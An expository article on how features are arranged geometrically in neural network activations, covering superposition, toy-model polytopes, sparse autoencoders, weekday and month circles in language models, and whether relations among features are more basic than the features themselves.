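# Geometric arrangements of features in neural networks, and whether relations among features are more basic than the features

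## Features, directions and the question about relations

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights learned in training, adds the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a set of probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. The lists computed between the input and the output are called activations. Interpretability researchers study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and they want to know what the activations represent.

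A list of numbers is also a point. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and several thousand fix a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, where lengths and angles follow the same formulas. A layer's activation space is the space whose points are the possible states of that layer.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. The term has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network has learned but chemists have not. They leaned towards a third definition, which they admit is slightly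 circular. It says that a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, defines features as the fundamental units of representation and compares them to cells in biology. On that view, features are more basic than the patterns they form.

### Features as directions

It would be convenient if every feature had its own neuron. Some do, but many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a line through activation space, and moving along it usually changes many neurons at once. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is a sum of features, each with its own direction:

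h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here h is the activation, w₁ is the vector for feature 1, and f₁ is the strength of that feature on the current input. The sum is sparse, meaning that nearly all the strengths are zero on any one input.

The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". This evidence is less consistent than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. Another argument comes from how networks are built. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of linear maps, and Elhage and colleagues point out that a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction.

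The linear representation hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that all features are directions, and researchers have published counterexamples to it. The weak version is that some features are directions, which Lee and colleagues consider so loose that hardly any result could refute it. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), found a different ambiguity in the original statement of the hypothesis, which he had helped to write. It did not distinguish the claim that each feature is one-dimensional from the claim that features behave linearly, meaning that two features present together add up and a more intense feature is a longer vector. A two-dimensional feature could still add and scale in this way. Olah considers adding and scaling more important, because most methods would still work if some features were two-dimensional, but not if features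 did not add.

### Three features in two dimensions

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Suppose that a layer with two neurons carries three features: the text is in French, it mentions a dog, it contains a date. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the layout in which the three directions stand 120° apart, one that Elhage and colleagues had found in small trained networks. With 0.87 standing in for √3/2, the vectors can be:

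- French: w₁ = (1, 0)
- dog: w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- date: w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Superposition means storing more features than the space has dimensions. Suppose a text activates the French feature at strength 2 and the dog and date features not at all. The activation is then 2w₁ = (2, 0). We read each feature by taking the inner product of the activation with the feature's vector, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. The three readings are 2, −1 and −1, while the true strengths are 2, 0 and 0. The two −1s are interference. An active feature changes the reading of any other feature whose direction is not perpendicular to its own. Here, a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, recovers the true strengths exactly.

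If the French text, still at strength 2, also mentions a dog at strength 1, the activation moves to (1.5, 0.87) and the readings are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. After the ReLU, only the French feature remains, weaker than before, and the dog feature is lost. If all three features are active at equal strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is (0, 0). A text with none of the features has the same activation, so no method of reading could tell the two texts apart.

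Superposition therefore works when features are rarely active together. It is also much easier in large spaces than in the plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can hold exponentially many features and still allow a linear readout of each. But Shi and colleagues cite a result that if one fixed linear readout must work for every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow nearly as the square of the number active at once.

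### The Gram matrix

The usual measure of how two vectors stand to each other is cosine similarity, their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors in the example all have length 1, so the inner product and the cosine similarity are the same number. The table of all the inner products is the Gram matrix:

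| | French | dog | date |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| dog | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| date | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Rotating the whole figure a quarter-turn anticlockwise gives every vector new coordinates, (0, 1), (−0.87, −0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), but doesn't change the table. The entry for dog and date, for instance, is now −0.75 + 0.25, which is still −0.5. Reflecting the figure doesn't change the table either.

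The arrangement can also be recovered from the table alone. The diagonal fixes every length at 1, so French can go anywhere on the circle of radius 1. Dog must then be 120° from it, on either side, which leaves only one place for date. The only free choices are where French goes and which side dog is on, and changing them just rotates or reflects the arrangement. In any number of dimensions, the Gram matrix fixes the arrangement of a set of vectors, meaning their angles, distances and ordering, up to rotation and reflection.

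The same three features could instead be arranged with French at (1, 0), dog at (−1, 0) and date at (0, 1). A French text (strength 2) with a date (strength 1) is then read back exactly, as 2, 0 and 1, whereas the triangle gave 1.5, 0 and 0. However, French and dog now cancel when they have equal strength. The two layouts contain the same features but differ in which combinations they preserve.

The angles between features may not be meaningful in every layer. Elhage and colleagues observe that for some layers, such as word embeddings (the vectors with which a language model begins), one can apply any reversible linear transformation to the activations and undo it in the next layer's weights without changing the network's behavior. They use this to argue that single coordinates mean nothing in such a layer. The transformation need not be a rotation, so the same argument applies to angles.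 For example, dividing every vertical coordinate in the triangle by 1.73 moves dog and date to (−0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), which makes them perpendicular. If the next layer stretches the plane back, the output does not change. The three vectors still sum to zero after the transformation.

So we can learn about a network's computation from an angle only if we also know the weights that take the layer as input, or have some reason to prefer one inner product over the others. Park and colleagues proposed such an inner product in 2024 and reported that concepts which can vary independently are perpendicular under it. Critics replied, as Lee and colleagues recount, that random vectors are also nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions.

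### Finding the directions in a trained network

In the example the directions were known in advance. In a real model nobody knows them, and the standard tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE for short), a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few vectors out of a large set. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned vector and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂. Training lowers a sum of two costs:

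‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of nonzero strengths)

The squared distance penalizes bad reconstructions, the count penalizes using many vectors, and λ sets the balance between them. The learned vectors are the dictionary entries. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied one such dictionary for Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. The dictionary had about 16,000 entries, of which 41 on average were active at a time.

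Much of the literature calls these entries features, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes this usage as dominant. The usage is risky because a sparse autoencoder is designed on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions, so it will return directions whatever the network contains. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

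Researchers often use principal component analysis to see how vectors or activations are arranged. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two directions gives the two-dimensional projection that loses the least variation. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, applied the method to nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth and found that two components accounted for over 95% of the variation.

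### Three senses of "more basic"

The features in trained networks often look more orderly than superposition alone would predict. Small networks place features at the corners of polytopes (flat-sided figures, such as the triangle above), and language models place the days of the week around a circle in calendar order. If superposition were the only influence, the angles between features would mostly be a by-product of crowding. Features would lie as nearly perpendicular as the space allowed, and it would not matter which ones were neighbors. Some researchers conclude from the observed order that the field has been studying the wrong unit. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) ends by proposing that meaning lies "not in single atoms, but in the structure they collectively induce". This raises the question of whether the relations among features are more basic than the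 features.

The question is hard to answer as it stands, because "more basic" can be a claim about description, about causal explanation or about identity.

As a claim about description, the view that relations are more basic says that a list of features without their arrangement leaves something out. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes testing an explanation by whether someone who had only that explanation could build an activation space that works as well as the original. If the explanation named every feature, said when each is active, and allowed any nearly perpendicular placement, the essay argues that the copy would fail because it would have the weekdays but not their order. The explanation could include all the vectors, but a vast table of numbers that nobody understands explains little.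 This is a good argument against the bare list, but a weaker argument for putting relations first, because anyone who has the vectors can calculate the Gram matrix from them, and the placement may just be one more fact about each feature.

The causal claim is that the network's computation depends on the arrangement. The two layouts of French, dog and date show how it could, since the same readout rule gives different answers in each. Testing whether a given network does depend on its arrangement requires steering, which means changing the activations during a run and watching the output. A plot or a successful decoding is not enough, because the network may not use a circle that appears in the plot, and later layers may not use the decoded information. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports a steering experiment that moved a model's state along a circle.

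The identity claim is the strongest, and holds that a feature is what it is only through its place in the arrangement. Tuesday would be whatever sits between Monday and Wednesday, and nothing else would make it Tuesday. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) lists the general position as non-eliminative structuralism, on which entities exist but their position in a structure defines them. On the ordinary view, a feature is the French feature because French text activates it. The triangle is a problem for the identity claim, at least in its simplest form. Swapping any two labels in the triangle's Gram matrix leaves the matrix unchanged, so nothing in the arrangement marks one corner as French rather than dog. A defender can appeal to less symmetrical arrangements, or count relations to inputs and outputs as part of a feature's place, though the ordinary view already relied on relations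 to inputs.

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute over structural realism. John Worrall brought this position into the current debate in 1989 as the view that we should trust our best theories about the structure of the world but not about the nature of the unobservable things in it. *Structural Realism* (2007), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits James Ladyman with distinguishing this epistemic form from an ontic one, which holds that relations are at least as fundamental as the things they relate.

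A single case can settle one of these claims and leave another open. Suppose the months form a circle only because of how often their names occur near other words. A list of the twelve months would still omit the circle, whether or not any later layer used it. And if steering showed that a later layer did use it, we still would not know whether "March" would be the same feature if it were moved to another spot and the weights that read it were adjusted to match.

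## Antipodal pairs and polytopes in small trained models

The vectors for French, dog and date were laid out by design. Finding out which arrangements training produces requires a network with known features, which Elhage and colleagues built in 2022. Each input is a list of random numbers, and each number is the strength of one feature. The network compresses the list into fewer numbers and then has to reconstruct it.

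### The toy model

An input x has n entries. Each entry is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. At S = 0.9, any given feature is absent from nine inputs in ten. The network multiplies x by a table of weights W, which yields an activation h with only m numbers, where m is smaller than n. Column i of the table is the vector for feature i, written Wᵢ, so h is a sum of strengths times vectors, as in the linear representation hypothesis. The network then reads each feature by taking the inner product of h with the feature's own vector, adds a learned constant, and applies a ReLU:

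h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to lower the loss, which is the squared error of the restored list, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ that the experimenters set:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The output depends on W only through WᵀW, the Gram matrix of the feature vectors, which contains their inner products and therefore determines their lengths. Two of these networks with the same Gram matrix and the same constants give the same output on every input, however their vectors are oriented. This is about as favorable a case as one could build for the view that relations come first. But the features are defined before training. Feature 3 is whatever the third number of the input measures, and training determines only its vector.

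Elhage and colleagues trained such networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the inputs were dense, the network represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two antipodal pairs, in which the two features point in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, all five features formed a pentagon.

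None of this happens without the ReLU. For a purely linear version of the network, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as features get vectors of full length. The second grows with every nonzero inner product, positive or negative, and representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total. With a ReLU, a negative inner product is harmless as long as only one feature is active, as in the triangle of French, dog and date. As sparsity rises, inputs with several active features become rare, so negative inner products are harmless for nearly all inputs with any active features.

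### Two features on one line

An antipodal pair can represent two features in one dimension with weights +1 and −1 and b = 0. The activation is then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two readings are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| True strengths | h | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 |
| 0 and 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 and 0.6 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

Recovery is perfect when one feature is active and fails when both are.

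Shi and colleagues calculate when storing two features as an antipodal pair gives a lower error than storing only one. They assume each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and is on with probability p, independently of the other. A network that keeps only the first feature makes an error whenever the second is on, so its expected squared error is p. The antipodal pair makes errors only when both are on, which has probability p², but it then misses both, so its expected squared error is 2p². The pair is better whenever p is below one half. If each feature is on 5% of the time, the expected squared errors are 0.005 for the pair and 0.05 for the single feature.

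The ReLU is essential here too. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of h captures only half the variance of either feature, no matter how rare the features are. A linear probe (a linear readout fitted to the activations) would therefore get a mediocre score for a feature that the network recovers almost perfectly.

### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues measured how much room each feature gets with a quantity they call feature dimensionality:

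Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator is near 1 if the network represents the feature fully and near 0 if it drops the feature. The denominator adds up how far every feature's vector, including Wᵢ, extends along Ŵᵢ. A feature of full length that is perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1.

In the antipodal pair, both features lie entirely along the same line, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a regular pentagon, each feature has two neighbors at 72°, with a cosine of 0.31, and two other features at 144°, with a cosine of −0.81. The denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81², or 2.5, so D = 2/5, which is two dimensions divided equally among five features.

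The main experiment used 400 equally important, independent features and 30 dimensions. As sparsity rose, the average number of dimensions per feature did not fall smoothly. It stayed near 1 for a while and then near 1/2 over a wide range, where the features had formed antipodal pairs. When Elhage and colleagues plotted the features one by one, their dimensionalities clustered at particular fractions, each belonging to a particular figure:

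| Figure | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism resembles a cube with its top face turned by 45°. Chemists know it as a solution to the Thomson problem of placing charges on a sphere to minimize their total repulsion. If every represented feature has length 1, the constants are zero and only one feature is active at a time, lowering the network's loss is a similar problem of placing points on a sphere to minimize an energy. Unlike in the electrical case, only pairs of points less than 90° apart contribute to this energy.

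These figures have one, two or three dimensions, but the hidden space had 30. The features had split into small groups that lay in perpendicular subspaces. For example, the Thomson solution for five charges is a triangle with one point above it and one below. If the five points shared their three dimensions equally, each would have a dimensionality of 3/5. Elhage and colleagues instead found a dimensionality of 2/3 for features in triangles and 1/2 for those in antipodal pairs. Features in different groups do not interfere with each other, which limits how many errors can add up when one feature is read.

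They wrote that the structure seemed in some ways "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly peculiar to their model.

### Unequal and correlated features

Real features are not equally common, and they are not independent. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a pentagon and made one of them rarer. The other four moved into the space around it. Once the rare feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement switched abruptly to two antipodal pairs, and the rare feature's vector shrank to zero. In this network, a feature's vector therefore also depends on how common the other features are.

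They made sets of correlated features that were always active together, as fur, ears and eyes might be in pictures of animals, and anti-correlated sets in which at most one feature could be active at a time. With two pairs of features in a plane, correlated partners ended up perpendicular and anti-correlated partners ended up opposite each other. As the hand-worked example shows, opposite features spoil each other's readings when both are active, which would happen constantly with correlated features but never happens with anti-correlated ones.

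Three pairs of correlated features do not fit into a plane with the partners at right angles, so the partners lay side by side in a hexagon. Six independent features do not form a hexagon. When Elhage and colleagues made the features more frequent, each pair in turn merged into a single vector for the sum of its two features, much as principal component analysis would combine them. In a larger network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, the features within each set were perpendicular to one another, and all the interference was between the sets.

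The angle between two features in these networks therefore depends on how often they occur together, and not necessarily on what they mean. Two features can be antipodal because they are opposites, like heads and tails, or because they belong to subjects that rarely come up in the same text. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind of sharing incidental and gives marine biology and abstract algebra as an example. It calls sharing structural when features occupy a common subspace because the network needs the relations between them, and gives the days of the week as an example.

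### A spectral theory of the shapes

Ivanov and colleagues have since explained why the fractions occur. Their main tool is the frame operator, F = WWᵀ, which has one row per dimension, whereas the Gram matrix, WᵀW, has one row per feature. Relabeling the features reorders the rows and columns of the Gram matrix but doesn't change F, because F is a sum over all the features.

Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in the horizontal plane, while heads and tails form an antipodal pair on the vertical axis. Here the operator F multiplies every vector in the plane by 3/2 and every vector on the axis by 2. The plane and the axis are therefore eigenspaces of F, meaning sets of vectors that it scales by a single factor, and the factors are its eigenvalues. The reciprocal of each eigenvalue is the dimensionality of each feature in that group,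 which is 2/3 for rock, paper and scissors and 1/2 for heads and tails.

The general result concerns the sum of all the features' dimensionalities, which can never exceed m, the number of dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features each, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 0.99, and found that the total came close to m throughout. They then proved that if the total is exactly m, each feature lies within a single eigenspace of F. In outline, each Dᵢ has an upper bound, and these bounds add up to m when W has full rank, so the total can reach m only if every feature meets its bound. The bound comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which becomes an equality here only if the feature's vector lies within a single eigenspace.

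The features in each eigenspace therefore form a tight frame, which means that their vectors together cover every direction of that subspace equally. If the vectors also have equal lengths, each feature's dimensionality is the number of dimensions in the subspace divided by the number of features in it, which is why the plateaus occur at simple fractions.

The frame operator F ignores labels, but it also loses some of the relations among features, so it doesn't determine their shape. Two antipodal pairs at right angles in a plane make F stretch every vector by 2. Four vectors at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° do the same, although the interference among them is different. If equal-length features outnumber the dimensions by exactly one, the tight frame must be a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three), except that some of its vectors may be reversed, because reversing a vector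 leaves F unchanged. To identify the shape, Ivanov and colleagues return to the Gram matrix of each group.

They conclude that the geometry relating features is as important as the features, but their evidence comes from a favorable setting, as they partly acknowledge. They attribute their clean results to the training signal in this network passing only through the Gram matrix, and they have checked only in toy models that the total reaches m. Even in those models, some features at high sparsity spread over several eigenspaces.

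Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, describes an extreme case of 160 features in 20 dimensions at 99% sparsity. Each feature overlapped slightly with a great many others, rather than forming a small, separate polytope with a few. Bal reports a dimensionality of about 0.08 for every feature, but the formula used leaves out the rescaling of Wᵢ to length 1. Including it gives about 0.11, so the features together use about 18 of the 20 dimensions, which is near the limit even without polytopes.

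Changing the loss can also remove the polytopes. Shi and colleagues describe a 2022 analysis in which Scherlis and colleagues replaced the ReLU network's loss with a quadratic one. Where the ReLU network forms many small polytopes, the quadratic loss favors one large block in which all the superposed features share dimensions. Superposition therefore does not by itself imply small polytopes such as pentagons. Other correlations in the data can produce clusters, or circles if the correlations run in a cycle.

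### Which feature sits next to which

If the features are interchangeable, the loss doesn't determine which of them are neighbors on the pentagon. Placing feature 1 next to feature 2 is no better than placing it next to feature 4. Two training runs should therefore produce the same shape but arrange the features around it in different orders.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, measured this agreement in a related network, a classifier. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the network has to identify the class with the most evidence after passing the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The network has no ReLU, and its loss differs from the one used in 2022, so the figures below do not measure the original polytopes.

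Stevinson and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points, or seeds, under each of three conditions. In the uncorrelated condition, the inputs were independent. In the paired condition, each class had a partner that was active at the same time. In the global condition, the classes had positions around a circle, and adjacent classes were often active together. For each network, they listed the cosine between each pair of class vectors, then correlated these lists between each pair of networks in the same condition, which gave 45 comparisons per condition. A low correlation means the arrangements differ by more than a rotation.

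| Inputs | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The angle between two classes in one network is a very weak predictor of the angle between the same two classes in another network when the inputs are independent, but a nearly perfect one when the inputs have global correlations.

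The measure compares features by label, so it cannot distinguish a different shape from the same shape with its corners relabeled. Suppose one run places five features around a pentagon in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The two pentagons have the same shape, but all the neighbors in one are non-neighbors in the other, so the correlation between the two lists of cosines is −1.

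An experiment with image classifiers separates shape from order more clearly. Stevinson and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the tables of cosines agreed closely between seeds, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on the width of the layer. Cats, for instance, tended to be near dogs. They then took a classifier already trained on over 14 million other images and fine-tuned it on the same ten classes, which it learned almost perfectly. The classes were about equally spaced in every run, but their order was random. Their explanation is that networks trained from scratch all confuse the same classes, which keeps the order similar between seeds, while the fine-tuned networks make too few mistakes to favor any order.

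These results count against the claim that a feature's identity depends only on its position among the other features. In the uncorrelated networks, class 3 has different neighbors in different runs but does the same job in all of them. We therefore have to use its inputs and outputs, rather than its position, to identify it as the same feature across runs.

The arrangement still affects behavior. Stevinson and colleagues studied adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a network give the wrong answer without changing the right answer. To push the network from class j towards class k most efficiently, an attacker should change the evidence for each class i in proportion to the inner product of wᵢ with wₖ − wⱼ, where wᵢ is the vector for class i. In their example, class 1 is at (1, 0) and class 2 is at (0, 1). If class 3 is at (0.71, 0.71), its inner product with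 (−1, 1) is zero, so an attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 is at (0.71, −0.71), the inner product is −1.41, and the attack works largely by reducing the evidence for class 3.

Attacks designed for one network succeeded on another 5% of the time in the uncorrelated condition, 33% in the paired condition and 98% in the global condition. Networks that solve the same task equally well have different weak points, and the angles between their features predict what those weak points are. This supports the causal claim about relations among features in a network small enough for every angle to be known.

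### One dictionary entry for two features

A sparse autoencoder trained on such a network should ideally return one dictionary entry per feature, but antipodal pairs prevent this. Bal trained an 8-dimensional version of the 2022 toy model on 32 features of declining importance. The network represented 22 of them and dropped the rest. Bal then trained a sparse autoencoder with 128 entries on the activations, allowing at most four entries to be active at once, and looked for the entry closest to each feature.

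The usual standard ignores the sign of the cosine, so it can count one entry as a match for two opposite features. By that standard the result was perfect, since all 22 features had an entry with a cosine of at least 0.90 in absolute value. But entry 78 was the best match for both feature 1 and feature 8, an antipodal pair with a cosine of −0.9998. Entry 78 points along feature 1 and was active on every test input that contained it. The encoder sets negative readings to zero, so entry 78 was never active on 500 inputs that contained feature 8, even though its cosine with feature 8 was 0.9997 in absolute value. Features 0 and 5 shared another entry in the same way.

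Deleting entry 78 from the reconstruction therefore has no effect on feature 8. But when Bal forced the entry to a negative value, the network's output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. Someone monitoring entry 78 would never see feature 8, even though they could control it precisely by steering with that entry. Training the autoencoder better does not help, because a more accurate autoencoder finds the shared line more exactly.

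The audit covers one toy network and one seed per autoencoder. Bal also tried the method on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, but only 7 of 83 concepts passed even a looser matching test, and one of those 7 had an entry that was never active. These are too few to tell whether antipodal pairs were responsible. The toy case does show that a line is not enough to identify a feature. One also needs to know which end the feature occupies and whether another feature occupies the other end.

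### Categories as simplices in language models

Polytopes also appear in research on full-sized language models, but for a different reason. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) represents a property such as being an animal as a vector. It represents a category with members such as mammal, bird and fish as the polytope whose corners are the members' vectors. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that this polytope is typically a simplex.

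In the toy model, three features form a triangle because they must share two dimensions. Their vectors point away from one another and interfere. A language model has thousands of dimensions, so three animal classes are not forced into two. Their vectors still form a triangle, because any three points do unless they lie on one line. Likewise, any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and with enough dimensions almost any set of vectors forms a simplex.

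Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues supported this objection with experiments in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025). They made up categories from random, unrelated concepts and found that these formed simplices just as the animal categories did. The same geometry appeared when they replaced the model's unembedding vectors, which turn its last activation into a score for each possible next word, with random ones. They also questioned a second finding of Park and colleagues, that in a hierarchy of concepts the vector for the parent ("animal") is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent ("bird" minus "animal"). They attributed this to random vectors being nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, especially after whitening, a step in the method that linearly transforms the vectors so that they spread equally in all directions.

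In a reply to the forum post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the Park group agreed that their first experiments had lacked baselines, and they added two. One assigned each child concept a random parent. The cosines were then clearly different from zero, while those for the true parents stayed near zero, so high dimension alone does not explain the result. The other shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words but kept the category hierarchy.

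The random-parent test addresses perpendicularity well, but it does not make the simplices stronger evidence. Even a perfectly regular simplex would be weak evidence, because random vectors of equal length are almost perpendicular and therefore almost equally far apart. Training can also produce regular simplices. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes work from 2020 on neural collapse, in which a classifier's final-layer activations for each class converge on one corner of a simplex. It also describes later work that finds a similar structure in language models by treating next-word prediction as classification. The equally spaced classes in the fine-tuned image classifier were an instance of neural collapse, and their order was random.

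## Circles for days and months: how they were found and defined

The corners of a regular simplex are all equally far apart, so they have no order. The days of the week do have an order, and Engels and colleagues found that language models place them around a circle in that order. They found this while investigating whether language models have features that need more than one dimension. They studied two models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, which has about seven billion weights and was made by the French company Mistral AI.

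### The search

Engels and colleagues began with sparse autoencoders. For GPT-2, they used a published autoencoder for layer 7 with about 25,000 dictionary entries. For Mistral, they trained their own, with 65,536 entries per layer, and searched the one for layer 8.

They first grouped entries that point in similar directions. In Mistral, they linked each entry to the two others with the highest cosine similarity, cut every link with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected piece as a cluster, which gave about 2,700 clusters. Entries on opposite sides of a circle have a cosine near −1, but a chain of neighbors can still connect them. If the cutoff is too low, the weekday entries merge into one giant cluster with everything else, and if it is too high, they separate into single entries, but the weekday cluster appears over a fair range in between. For GPT-2, they used spectral clustering,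 a standard method that divides items by similarity into a preset number of groups, in this case 1,000.

They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. They ran text through the model and the autoencoder, set the strength of every entry outside the cluster to zero, and used the decoder to add up the rest. They skipped any activation for which the whole cluster was inactive. This produced a cloud of points for each cluster.

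Finally, Engels and colleagues applied principal component analysis to each cloud and looked at the plots. In GPT-2, one cloud had the seven days in calendar order around a circle, another had the twelve months, and a third had the years of the twentieth century. They found the circles for days and months again in Mistral. The circle usually appears in the second and third components. The first component measures intensity, which also sets a point's distance from the center of the circle, so they suggest thinking of the whole figure as a cone.

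The points in these plots are activations rebuilt from dictionary entries, and the entries themselves are less orderly. Joseph Bloom, who trained the GPT-2 autoencoder, plotted the weekday entries alone and reported the result in a comment on the Apollo Research essay. The days were still in the correct order, but this was much less obvious, and the entries tended to respond to several days of the week with different strengths. The clear circle is therefore made of states that several entries produce together, rather than of one entry per day.

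### Why one circle takes many entries

The search relies on autoencoders using many similar entries to represent one two-dimensional feature. They do this because an entry's strength cannot be negative and every active entry increases the training loss.

A point at 45° on a circle of radius 1 has coordinates (0.71, 0.71). An autoencoder with one entry along each axis needs both entries to rebuild it, each at strength 0.71. A single entry pointing at 45° can rebuild it at strength 1. The single entry gets a smaller penalty whether the penalty counts active entries (1 instead of 2) or adds up their strengths (1 instead of about 1.4). Many autoencoders add up strengths because training cannot lower a count in small steps. The same holds for every other angle between the axes, so an autoencoder with spare entries keeps placing them around the circle.

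Engels and colleagues tested this on points spread evenly around a circle. An autoencoder with two entries had to use both for every point. With ten entries, the autoencoder spread them around the circle and used only some at a time, and the sparsity penalty fell from 1.93 to about 1.27. The entries landed in different places from one training run to the next, because no position on an evenly filled circle is better than another.

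How many entries a circle needs depends on the error one will accept. If only one entry may be active at a time, N evenly spaced entries leave an error of up to sin(π/N) on a circle of radius 1. An error of at most 0.1 takes 32 entries, and an error of at most 0.05 takes 63. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a general lower bound. For a feature with d dimensions, when at most k entries may be active at once and k is smaller than d, the number of entries is at least

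C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the length of the activation, ε is the permitted error and C is a constant that does not depend on ε. For a circle with k = 1 the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the bound. For a three-dimensional feature the exponent is 2, and halving the error quadruples it.

Once k reaches d, a set of d perpendicular entries can rebuild the feature exactly. But Dalili and Mahdavi also proved that if the loss includes a penalty on the sum of the entries' strengths, an extra entry still lowers the total loss, provided that the penalty is not too large. That proof does not cover autoencoders that fix the number of active entries. In Mistral 7B, they found 77 entries that respond to the names of months. The 12 largest contributors supplied only 28% of the set's activation on those names.

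### What counts as one feature

Plotting any two unrelated features against each other gives a cloud of points in a plane, so such a cloud does not establish a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function f that gives a list of numbers for each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if rotating and shifting the coordinates can split them into two parts, a and b, that meet either of two conditions.

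- The feature is separable if a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).
- The feature is a mixture if p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), where the two terms never overlap and w is between 0 and 1. The symbol δ(b) means that b is exactly zero, so a fraction w of the points lies in a space with fewer dimensions.

A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation and shift is irreducible.

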